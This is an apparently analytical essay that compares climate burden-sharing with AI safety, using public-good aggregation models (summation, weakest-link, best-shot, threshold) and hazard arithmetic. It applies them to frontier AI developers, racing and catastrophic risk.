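# Climate-style burden-sharing and the provision of AI safety

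## How climate burden-sharing works

Burden-sharing means dividing the cost of a common task among countries according to criteria such as wealth, past responsibility or capacity. Climate policy is the most developed example. Nearly every government accepted in the 1990s that the world had to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and much of climate diplomacy since has been an argument over who should cut how much and who should pay. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge, and the planned global effort is the sum of these pledges.

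Countries each pledge a share of emission cuts, and they could do the same for AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The United Nations has drawn this parallel in a passage quoted in the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, saying that in both fields the costs fall unevenly and poorer countries need help to meet them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, used lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether advanced AI fits the economic concept of a public good. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, urged the organisers of AI summits to learn from the climate conferences, but conceded that the two problems are structured differently. Emissions come from everywhere, whereas a few nations, chiefly the United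 States and China, control the most advanced AI. How much that difference matters depends on why shares work for the climate, which is as much a matter of physics and economics as of diplomacy.

### Public goods and the ways contributions combine

A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use does not deplete. A country that never cuts its emissions has the same climate as one that has spent heavily on cutting them, so countries are tempted to free ride. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

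Countries have a strong incentive to leave emissions cuts to others, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) costs $30 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, and that this damage would be shared equally among fifty countries. A country that cuts a tonne alone pays $30 and avoids $2 of damage to itself. If all fifty cut a tonne, each pays $30 and avoids $100 of damage. Every country gains from the joint effort, but each would gain more if the other forty-nine made the cuts without it. Climate agreements are meant to get governments to cut emissions together despite this incentive.

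All public goods have the free-rider problem, but they differ in their aggregation technology, the rule by which separate contributions combine into the amount of the good that everyone gets. The level of a summation good is the total of all contributions, so one actor's effort can replace another's. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether an island floods. The largest single contribution sets the level of a best-shot good. For example, one successful mission to deflect an asteroid protects the whole planet, and several weaker missions cannot substitute for it. A threshold good is provided only once contributions reach a minimum total, like a bridge that is useless until it spans the river.

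Dividing a task into national shares works most naturally when the result is the sum of each country's contribution. If the result depends on the smallest contribution, a country that doubles its share achieves nothing when its neighbour does nothing. A hundred small shares may also be worth less than one large one if only the largest contribution counts. Whether national shares suit climate policy therefore depends largely on whether emissions cuts are additive.

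### Why emission cuts add up

It very nearly is. Carbon dioxide and the other main greenhouse gases stay in the air long enough to spread around the globe, and a tonne from Lagos warms Norway as much as a tonne from Oslo does. Warming also follows the running total of CO2 closely. The IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, has high confidence in a near-linear relationship between the two. Its best estimate is that each 1,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 raises the global surface temperature by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. In symbols,

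warming from CO2 ≈ 0.45°C × (cumulative CO2 in gigatonnes ÷ 1,000).

People emitted about 2,390 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019, which by this rule accounts for a little under 1.1°C of warming. Under the rule, a tonne adds the same amount of warming whichever country emitted it.

The same relationship can be used in reverse to calculate a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 the world can still emit before it reaches a given temperature. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the budget for 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level. Human-induced warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and the paper sets aside another 0.10°C for the future effect of everything other than CO2. The remaining 0.16°C, at 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes, allows roughly 360 gigatonnes from the middle of that decade. The world had emitted 213 of those by the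 end of 2025, and the paper deducts 7 more for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. After rounding, the paper's budget is 130 gigatonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

The latest figure for the remaining carbon budget is 150 gigatonnes, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published on 10 November. The project's researchers expect total emissions of 43.3 gigatonnes in 2026, so the budget would last less than four years at that rate.

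The remaining carbon budget is an uncertain estimate that does not simply shrink by the amount emitted, so a later estimate can be larger than an earlier one. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the 130-gigatonne estimate did not fall from one year to the next, despite some 42 gigatonnes of emissions, because scientists had found a smaller rise in human-induced warming than they expected. That estimate gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, while the budget for an 83% chance is only 30 gigatonnes. Forster and colleagues point out that success or failure in cutting other pollutants could move the budget by about 200 gigatonnes in either direction, which is more than the entire remaining budget. These uncertainties concern the size of the budget, but each tonne of CO2 draws on it equally, whoever emits it.

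Adding up emissions gives a close but imperfect estimate of their effect on the climate. Soot and sulphate particles stay in the air only briefly and act more regionally than CO2, and scientists cannot rule out tipping points at which ice sheets or forests would change abruptly. Treating the effect as proportional to emissions is still a good guide for cuts of the size that a single country makes.

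If a rich country and a poor country each cut 10 million tonnes (0.01 gigatonnes) of CO2, each cut avoids about 4.5 millionths of a degree of warming, on the IPCC's best estimate. The effect on the climate is the same in both cases, so the choice of where to cut emissions depends on cost and fairness.

Suppose a tonne of emissions costs $100 to cut in the rich country, which has already made its cheap reductions, and $20 in the poor one. If each country cuts 10 million tonnes at home, the rich country spends $1 billion and the poor country $200 million. If the poor country made both cuts at $20 a tonne, the combined bill would fall from $1.2 billion to $400 million for the same total reduction. It is therefore cheaper to cut in the poor country but fairer to ask more of the rich country, which can better afford the expense and has probably emitted far more in the past.

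The conflict eases when one country can pay another to make its cuts. If the rich country pays the poor one $300 million to take over its 10 million tonnes, the rich country saves $700 million. The poor country spends $400 million and receives $300 million, so its net cost is $100 million instead of $200 million. In practice, costs rise as the cheap options run out, and governments disagree bitterly about what is fair, but their disagreement need not affect the temperature as long as somebody makes the cuts.

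### From Kyoto to the Paris Agreement

Both considerations appear in the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the founding treaty of the climate regime. Article 3, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits the parties to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries must act, but those with greater responsibility and means should do more, and developed countries should take the lead. The same article calls for measures that secure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". The reason for asking more of rich countries was largely historical. In the preamble, the parties noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions.

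A division of countries into rich and poor that looked reasonable in 1992 needs revising to stay reasonable as countries' cumulative emissions change. Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the Global Carbon Project's annual budget, reports that the United States remains the largest emitter of fossil CO2 since 1850, but that China's cumulative total overtook the European Union's in 2026.

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, applied the principle through numerical targets. According to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, it set binding targets for 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries and the European Union, averaging a cut of 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries joined without targets. According to the text on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl, the parties with targets accepted "assigned amounts" of emissions and counted all the listed gases in carbon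 dioxide equivalent.

Countries could trade because they measured emissions in a common unit. A government could meet part of its target by buying permits from another country or by paying for projects in the developing world. The UNFCCC secretariat's reason for allowing this, "It does not matter where emissions are reduced", could also serve as a definition of a summation good. Trading required record-keeping, so the protocol included annual emission inventories, national registries, a central transaction log and a compliance system. A levy on some transactions helped finance the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help people in developing countries cope with climate change.

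Kyoto's weakness was limited participation. The United States never ratified it. Perlo attributes the American backlash to China's exemption, because politicians saw that their own industries would face an emissions cap while a growing competitor could burn coal without one. A second round of targets, for 2013–2020, had a different set of participants. The amendment that created it came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

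Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each government now writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, instead of negotiating a total with other governments and dividing it. Article 4 requires every party to submit its plan to a public registry and renew it every five years. Each new plan must go beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The shared aim is to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

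The Paris Agreement uses a system of pledge and review, in which each party sets its own target, reports on it and is reviewed, without penalties for falling short. Parties must submit a plan and pursue measures towards it, but they have no legal duty to reach their targets. The Harvard International Review credits this freedom with attracting more than 190 parties, but also blames it for weak pledges and free riding, since governments that are behind on their own promises are reluctant to criticise others.

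The Paris Agreement kept a softer form of the distinction between developed and developing countries. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute emission cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries should step up their efforts and move towards such targets over time. The poorest countries and small island states may submit whatever plans suit their circumstances. The agreement also kept emissions trading. Under Article 6, one country can count reductions that took place in another, provided they do not both claim them.

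Nothing in the design guarantees that the pledges will add up to enough to meet the treaty's goals. The global stocktake is meant to address this by having the parties compare their collective progress with those goals. In the *Paris climate agreement walkthrough* (2015), Article 14 schedules the first stocktake for 2023 and another every five years after that. Each government is then supposed to take the result into account in its next plan.

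The other half of the bargain is financial support for developing countries' cuts, which the treaty promises on the grounds that more support "will allow for higher ambition". Developed countries had already committed in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and at the 2024 climate conference in Baku governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries in the lead. In the two-country example, these are payments from the country with money to the country where cuts are cheap, though they also fund adaptation, which does not cut emissions.

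### Four features that make shares workable

Climate burden-sharing relies on four features of the climate problem: contributions can be measured in a common unit, one contributor's effort can substitute for another's, partial success has value, and there is time to correct a shortfall. An agreement that assigned national shares of AI safety would need an equivalent of each.

Countries need a common unit to compare their climate pledges and add them up. Carbon dioxide equivalent converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the quantity of CO2 with a comparable warming effect. Estimates in this unit can still differ. For 2023, Forster and colleagues found that countries' own inventories came to 45.7 gigatonnes, against 56.3 on the method they use to follow IPCC assessments. Most of the gap arises because governments subtract the carbon that managed forests absorb, which the scientists'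 method treats as a natural process. The discrepancy is large, but its size and main cause are known, and both sides are measuring the same kind of thing.

Substitution means that one country's extra effort can make up for another's failure. The Global Carbon Project projects that in 2026 India's fossil emissions will rise by 4.4%, while China's will fall by 0.9%, those of the United States by 1.3% and the European Union's by 1.5%. The falls elsewhere outweigh India's rise, so the world total falls by 0.4%. A country that refuses to take part continues to emit and may attract some factories from countries with stricter rules, but it mostly does not undo the others' cuts, so an incomplete coalition can make a start.

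Partial success in cutting emissions is worthwhile because the damage increases gradually with warming. The Global Carbon Project's previous edition estimated the remaining carbon budgets from January 2026 at 170 gigatonnes for 1.5°C, 525 for 1.7°C and 1,055 for 2°C. If the world exceeds 1.5°C, it still has good reason to stay within the next limit, since heat extremes and many other changes are larger at 2°C than at 1.5°C, according to the IPCC. If governments deliver half of the emissions cuts they promised, they avoid roughly half as much warming. Crossing a tipping point would break this proportionality, but each tonne avoided lowers the chance of crossing one.

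Governments also have some time to correct a failed round of climate pledges. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity is warming the planet by about 0.27°C per decade, so if a five-year round of pledges changed nothing, temperatures would rise by roughly 0.14°C before governments could try again. That loss would be serious, but they could still partly recover from it.

They have already used up much of this slack. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". In principle, the world could bring temperatures back down by removing more CO2 than it emits. Forster and colleagues think removing CO2 would reverse a small overshoot about as effectively as emitting it caused the overshoot, but would reverse a large one less reliably. Very little removal capacity exists yet. By the Global Carbon Project's count,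 all the carbon removal now in operation, excluding new forests, offsets less than thirty minutes of a year's fossil emissions. Some of the harm would outlast any correction, because the oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly that sea levels will keep rising for centuries.

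## Economic models of how contributions combine

Economists long assumed that contributions to every public good add up, as emission cuts do. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with extending the theory in 1983 to weakest-link and best-shot goods.

### Sum, minimum, maximum and threshold

Let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for what each actor contributes, and G for the amount of the good that everyone then enjoys. The basic aggregation technologies are:

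- summation: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- threshold: G = T if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and G = 0 otherwise

In the threshold rule, T is the minimum total, and anything beyond it is wasted.

Suppose actor A contributes 6 units, B contributes 3 and C contributes 1. If the good is a sum, everyone has 10 units, and one more unit from A or C makes 11. If it is a weakest-link good, everyone has 1 unit. Another unit from A adds nothing, while another from C doubles the good to 2. If it is a best-shot good, everyone has 6 units, which A can raise to 7 with one more unit. C would have to add more than 5 units to make any difference. If the good has a threshold of 12, the 10 units produce nothing. One more unit from A or C alone would still produce nothing, but one from each would complete the good.

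Few real goods depend only on the smallest or the largest contribution, and Arce and Sandler think that milder versions are more common in international affairs. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones also help. One of their examples is the control of crop pests. In a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones also help. For example, the world had two polio vaccines, Salk's and Sabin's, and the second-best was still useful.

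Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the 1983 paper, gives a formula for the cases between summation and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where x₁ is now the smallest contribution.

If every weight is 1, the good is the sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is a weakest-link good. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, from the smallest contribution to the largest, the example gives 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4 units, and a unit from C adds four times as much as a unit from A. Reversing the order of the weights makes it a better-shot good.

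Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with a single formula:

G = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Each β measures how effective an actor's contributions are, and ρ (rho) determines how the actors' contributions combine. If every β is 1, ρ = 1 gives the ordinary sum. As ρ grows without limit, the result approaches the largest contribution, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest. At ρ = 2, the example gives √(36 + 9 + 1), or about 6.8.

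| Rule | A gives 6, B 3, C 1 | A adds a unit | C adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Threshold of 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker link, weights 1, ½, ¼ | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Better shot, weights ¼, ½, 1 | 7.75 | 8.75 | 8 |
| Weaker link, ρ = −1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Better shot, ρ = 2 | 6.78 | 7.68 | 7 |

The two formulas for a weaker-link good can give very different results when one party contributes nothing. If C contributes nothing, Hirshleifer's weights still leave everyone with 3 units, but in Cornes and Hartley's formula a single zero contribution reduces the good to zero whenever ρ is negative. Calling a good "weaker link" therefore does not settle whether any of it will be provided if one party refuses to contribute, which is often what negotiators most need to know.

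### What each actor stands to gain

The aggregation technology also changes what a self-interested actor will do. Suppose three identical actors can each give one unit or nothing. A unit costs the giver 1, and each unit of the resulting good is worth v to every actor.

Under summation with v = 0.4, an actor who contributes a unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so nobody contributes. Yet each unit is worth 1.2 to the three actors combined, and if all contributed, each would give up 1 and receive 1.2. This is the free-rider problem of the climate example, and it arises whenever v is between one third and 1. With v = 1.5, each actor gets back more than it gives up whatever the others do, so all three contribute. Some free riding returns if each additional unit brings less benefit, because an actor who already gets plenty of the good from others' contributions has less reason to add to it.

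A treaty may do little about this. Arce and Sandler point out that when the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions was adopted, most signatories had already made the required 30% cut or were well on their way to it. They argue that such treaties tend to formalize what governments would have done anyway.

With a weakest-link good, all three actors have to give before anyone benefits. At v = 0.4, they would spend 3 in total to gain 1.2, so nobody gives, which is the best outcome for everyone. At v = 1.5, each gains 0.5 if all give. An actor who holds back while the others give saves 1 but loses 1.5, so nobody is tempted to free ride. But an actor who gives when another holds back loses 1. "All give" and "none give" are therefore both equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. This is a problem of mutual assurance, in which each actor is willing to contribute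 only if confident that the others will.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) treats this as a matter of trust. It finds that a player's best reply is to match the smallest contribution among the others, and proposes that players commit to that response instead of to a fixed amount. Unlike a nationally determined contribution, such a pledge would read "we will match the smallest contribution that any of you makes".

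If actors can choose any amount, a weakest-link good has a range of equilibria, in each of which everyone gives the same amount. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest, since all prefer it. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this prediction, and they add a theoretical reason for doubt. If a good is very nearly, but not exactly, a weakest-link good and n players all give the same amount, a player who cuts back slightly lowers the good by only about 1/n of the cut, so players again have an incentive to free ride. In one of their examples, each player has an income of 12, and the best weakest-link equilibrium is 6 units however many people play. When the good is only nearly weakest-link, the equilibrium is about 3 units with three players and 1 unit with eleven.

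Arce and Sandler reach a similarly awkward result, in which making it more useful to act alone can leave both countries worse off. In their example, two countries can each give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. When a lone unit is worth 2 to each country, both can settle on giving 2 units, for a net gain of 4 each. If unmatched effort becomes somewhat more valuable, so that a lone unit is worth 3, both would still gain 4 from giving 2 units, but either can do better by cutting back. In the only stable outcomes without randomising, one country gives a single unit and gains 1, while the other gives nothing and gains 3.

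In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is inefficient when participants do not know one another's costs.

A best-shot good needs only one contribution. At v = 0.4, that contribution is worth 1.2 to the three actors together but only 0.4 to the giver, which is less than its cost of 1, so nobody gives unless the others help to pay. At v = 1.5, one actor will provide the good for a net gain of 0.5, while the other two gain 1.5 each without contributing, so each actor would prefer that another supply it.

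Suppose the three actors cannot agree on who should give, and each decides independently at random. In equilibrium, waiting must have the same expected payoff as giving, which is 0.5. This requires a one-in-three chance that at least one of the other two gives. Each actor therefore gives with a probability of about 18%, and about 54% of the time nobody gives, even though any of them would have gained by paying the whole cost.

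Threshold goods combine the problem of assurance with the problem of who contributes. With the earlier threshold of 12, v = 0.4 and no limit of one unit each, the finished good is worth 4.8 to each of the three actors. If 10 units are already in place, any of them would provide the missing 2. Equal shares of 4 are stable, because an actor who withdraws saves 4 and loses 4.8. It is also stable for nobody to contribute, because no actor would provide all 12 units alone.

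### Dividing the burden by wealth

Now suppose that A, B and C have wealth in the ratio 6:3:1 and agree to contribute in that proportion.

For a summation good, any division of 10 units of effort produces 10 units, so negotiators can choose the one they think fairest. Voluntary contributions to such a good have a related property that economists call neutrality. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley 2006), an earlier draft of the 2007 paper, shows that moving income between two contributors leaves the total unchanged as long as both keep contributing, because the one who receives a dollar gives a dollar more and the one who loses it gives a dollar less. The result assumes that effort costs everyone the same, which is not true of emission cuts, but it shows that the distribution of income need not matter much when contributions add up.

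For a weakest-link good, shares in proportion to wealth waste most of the effort. If A, B and C contribute 6, 3 and 1 units, they produce a good of 1, whereas equal contributions of 3⅓ would produce 3⅓. Payments can still be proportional to wealth if A spends 3⅓ units on its own part and transfers its other 2⅔ to B and C, so that they can each spend 3⅓ too. In practice, that means a common minimum standard with financial help for those who cannot afford to meet it.

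Contributors to a best-shot good do better by pooling their money. If A, B and C fund one project together, they get 10 units instead of 6. Cornes and Hartley show that a player can even gain by giving money to the provider. In their example, two players each have an income of 8, and each player's welfare is private spending multiplied by the amount of the good. If one player provides 4 units, that player's welfare is 16 and the free rider's is 32. If the would-be provider instead gives 4 units of income to the other player, the other provides 6 units. The giver's welfare is then 24 and the new provider's is 36. Both gain from making incomes less equal because the good depends on one player having enough to spend.

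If the threshold of 12 were divided in proportion to wealth, the shares would be 7.2, 3.6 and 1.2. If the finished good is worth 4.8 to each actor, A would pay more than it gains and might refuse, leaving the others with nothing. A proportional rule can hold only if the rich actor also values the good more, or if others can penalise it for refusing.

The economist Scott Barrett makes similar distinctions in a table reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI. For goods that depend on total effort, he expects industrialised countries to help developing ones pay. For goods that depend on a single best effort, countries need to share costs only if they provide the good collectively. For weakest-link goods, he stresses universal minimum standards, with shared financing in some cases.

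### From effort to the chance of failure

Safety differs from a bridge or a dyke in that even a great deal of effort only makes failure less likely. The economist Hal Varian built this into a model with computer security in mind, where reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, supposes that actor i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and so expects

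P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Here F is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Each additional unit of F raises that probability, but by less than the one before.

Suppose the probability of failure is e^(−F), so it shrinks by the same proportion with each unit of effort F. A bank values a working system at 10, its software supplier values it at 4, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. Each will add effort until a little more is worth no more than it costs, which happens when the probability of failure equals c/v, the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of a working system. The bank will therefore tolerate a 10% chance of failure and the supplier 25%.

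If efforts add up, the bank works until the risk is 10% and the supplier does nothing, because the risk is already lower than the supplier would have worked to reach. If the weaker effort determines reliability, the supplier stops when the risk is 25%, and further effort by the bank has no effect. This is the best equilibrium, but any lower level of matching effort is also an equilibrium. The efficient risk, counting both parties' interests, is about 7% when efforts add up and 14% when the weaker effort determines reliability. It is higher in the second case because each improvement requires work from both.

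In the best-shot case, Cornes and Hartley show that an actor other than the keenest can end up as the sole provider if the others would rather rely on it than pay for something better. Varian is therefore too optimistic in treating this case as equivalent to the sum, with the keenest actor doing all the work. In the example, the bank's payoff is 7.5 if it relies on the supplier's 75% reliable system and about 6.7 if it pays for a 90% reliable one itself. The system may therefore end up with a 25% chance of failure, even though the bank alone would have reduced it to 10%.

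Varian finds that when actors differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable under summation and less reliable under the weakest link. A larger group is more likely to include both a very willing actor, who can raise the total effort alone, and a very unwilling one, who can lower the minimum alone.

Leadership also has opposite effects in the two cases. With a weakest-link good, an actor who moves first can choose the highest level that the others will match, which solves the assurance problem. With a sum, Varian shows that the first mover may exploit its position by committing to do nothing, so going first does not always set a good example. The bank would do this, leaving the supplier to provide a system that fails 25% of the time instead of 10%.

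Varian also works out who should be liable when a system fails. Under summation, the actor who can reduce the risk most cheaply should be liable for everyone else's losses, which leads that actor to make the efficient effort. This rule does not work in general for a weakest link, where several parties must take care at once. A court should instead set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. The two liability rules correspond to the choice between dividing up a total and enforcing a common minimum.

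### How AI scholars have applied the scheme

AI safety can fall under more than one rule. AI Impacts considered a future in which governments develop AI far beyond human abilities. It treated the technical problem of controlling such AI as a single best effort, since one successful solution could serve everybody. But it classed agreements not to seize the benefits for one country as "mutual restraint", Barrett's category for goods that countries provide by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. Even a country with the money and talent to solve the technical problem would still need its rivals to show restraint.

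In their review *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) found that most writing in this area made little use of the social science of collective action. They emphasised the difference between situations where self-interest and the common interest align, such as agreeing on a shared platform, and those where they conflict, such as a dangerous race to build advanced AI. In a summary of the review, de Neufville (2021) also asks whether success depends mainly on one actor or requires something from many. This is a separate question from whether interests conflict. A weakest-link good needs everyone to contribute, but at v = 1.5 nobody has a reason to defect. At v = 0.4, a best-shot good goes unprovided even though it needs only one provider.

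Blomquist and colleagues go further and assign parts of AI safety to three of the rules. They put basic safety capabilities and monitoring under the weakest link, reasoning that unsafe development in any one jurisdiction could endanger all of them, much as a disease can spread from one unmonitored place. They class breakthroughs in robustness or formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as single best shots. Their example of aggregate effort is joint development of standards for assessing safety.

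In the best-shot category, a breakthrough protects everyone only if others can obtain and use it. Blomquist and colleagues themselves cast doubt on this condition, warning that research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, so governments may want to keep the results from their rivals. One state's discovery may then do nothing to make another state's systems safer.

Their example of aggregate effort is the least convincing. They compare assessment standards to the rules on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and say those rules needed comprehensive participation from the countries that made and used CFCs. Damage to the ozone layer does depend on total emissions, so Barrett's table puts ozone protection under aggregate effort. But countries can reduce the total without comprehensive participation. If countries responsible for 90% of CFCs stop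 using them, they achieve about 90% of the reduction that full participation would, provided that production does not move elsewhere.

The need for wide participation comes from that last condition. Blomquist and colleagues worry about "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with looser rules. This is a weakest-link problem, because if every developer who wants to avoid a standard can move to the one country without it, the laxest country largely determines how much protection the standard gives. The CFC rules also had a weakest-link problem, and Arce and Sandler class efforts to stop CFC smuggling as a weaker-link good. But the treaty began without every country, and its initial ratifiers included the major producers and consumers, which looks more like reaching a threshold of important participants.

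Barrett's table lists technical standards as a separate category, in which countries all do the same thing. Participation has to pass a threshold, but after that the standards need little enforcement or shared financing. AI assessment standards would resemble this category if developers gained by using the same tests as others. They would resemble a weakest-link good if developers gained by avoiding the tests. In either case, the benefit would not rise in proportion to the number of countries that sign up, even if experts from many countries help draft the standards.

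The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the weakest-link reading of restraint a firmer basis. In it, two AI firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. This risk depends on the leader's capability, and the other firm's adds nothing to it. Safety therefore depends on the firm that shows less restraint, and a firm that pauses while its rival races ahead does not reduce the risk.

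The firms' incentives depend on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up, is. In between, both are equilibria, so each firm would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same, as in the weakest-link game at v = 1.5. The model leaves out the firms' own efforts to speed up safety research, and those efforts might well combine in a different way.

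Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute accountability. It is now natural to hold leading developers and states responsible for making the most advanced systems safe, but this may become less so if safety is described as a good that the whole world must provide. More hopefully, they note that leading states might form a "privileged group" with enough resources and self-interest to provide the good whatever others do, which corresponds to v = 1.5 in the best-shot case. But they caution that great powers acting separately may provoke one another into racing.

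Their warning is sound, but the problem is the assumption that everyone must contribute a share to a public good, more than the word "public" itself. That assumption is reasonable for a summation good. A weakest-link or best-shot good is just as public, but whether anyone gets it can depend on a single developer, and assigning every country a share would not make that developer any less responsible.

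## Whether AI risks add up as emissions do

A serious objection to separating AI safety from emission cuts is that everyone's risk depends on all frontier developers together, since any of them could cause a catastrophe. Frontier developers are companies or state projects that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind, and compares several powers doing so to "global Russian roulette". Two rivals that each accept a 10% risk expose the world to a 19% risk, and a third raises it to 27%. These totals are close to the sums of the individual risks, and with a slightly different measure the risks add exactly.

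### Adding hazards

That measure is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that an actor's conduct causes a catastrophe, given that none has yet happened. Suppose a developer has a constant hazard of h per year, and divide the year into m short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval safely is about 1 − h/m. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − h/m)^m, which approaches e^(−h) as the intervals shrink. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances:

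e^(−h₁) × e^(−h₂) × … × e^(−hₙ) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)), or exp(−Σh) for short.

The world's risk therefore depends only on the sum of the hazards. In an invented example, five developers have annual hazards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The total is 0.05, which gives a risk of 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9% a year. If the first developer halves its hazard, the total falls to 0.04 and the risk to about 3.9%.

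The total also falls to 0.04 if the two safest developers eliminate their hazards, or if all five cut theirs by a fifth. Negotiators could therefore divide the work according to cost and fairness, as they do with emissions.

Even if safety is a weakest-link good, in the sense that a failure by any one developer harms everyone, the most hazardous developer is not the only one that matters. It matters most when its hazard is much larger than the others'. If the first developer's hazard were 0.20 and the other four had 0.001 each, eliminating those four would lower the risk only from 18.5% to 18.1%. With the original numbers, the first developer accounts for 40% of the total hazard, so the others are well worth including.

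Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has the same structure as other well-known coordination failures. Many actors each gain from a choice that harms the rest, all would be better off under mutual restraint, and agreements are hard to enforce. On Dasdan's rough index of severity, governing transformative AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. These conditions explain why actors are tempted to free ride, but they reveal little about how contributions combine. Problems that share this temptation can still differ in who has to act and how much partial success is worth.

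### How hazards differ from tonnes

Almost every country burns fossil fuels and can pledge to burn less, but only a country with a frontier developer has a hazard of this kind to cut. In the example, only five actors have anything to reduce. Other countries might pay a developer to be more careful, as a rich country can pay a poor one to cut emissions, but the reduction would still have to happen at the developer. Adding hazards together therefore supports burden-sharing among those who create them, a much smaller group than the parties to the Paris Agreement.

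AI risk also differs from warming in that a single event can cause the whole loss. Cutting emissions by a fifth avoids about a fifth of the warming they would have caused, but cutting AI developers' hazards by a fifth makes a catastrophe less likely, not smaller. At a total hazard of 0.05 a year, the chance of a catastrophe during a five-year round of pledges is 22%, and a cut of a fifth lowers it to 18%. A round of climate pledges that achieves nothing adds about 0.14°C of warming, and governments can try again afterward.

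Whether AI developers could try again after a disaster depends on how severe it is. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and note that learning from such a failure is impossible by definition. They use "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Governments could still respond to a disaster of that size with stricter rules.

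Partial success is also worth less when the danger is high, because risk is nearly proportional to total hazard only while the hazard is small. Suppose two developers each have a hazard of 1 over some dangerous period, which makes the combined risk 86%. Eliminating one developer's hazard lowers the risk by 23 percentage points, to 63%, and eliminating the other's lowers it by the remaining 63. An incomplete coalition therefore removes a smaller share of the risk than of the hazard, and the last developer to join reduces the risk most.

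Nobody can measure hazards the way countries measure tonnes of emissions. A world with a total hazard of 0.05 per year has a 78% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and a world with a hazard of 0.04 has an 82% chance. After five years without a catastrophe, nobody could tell from the record whether the developers had kept a promise to cut their hazards by a fifth.

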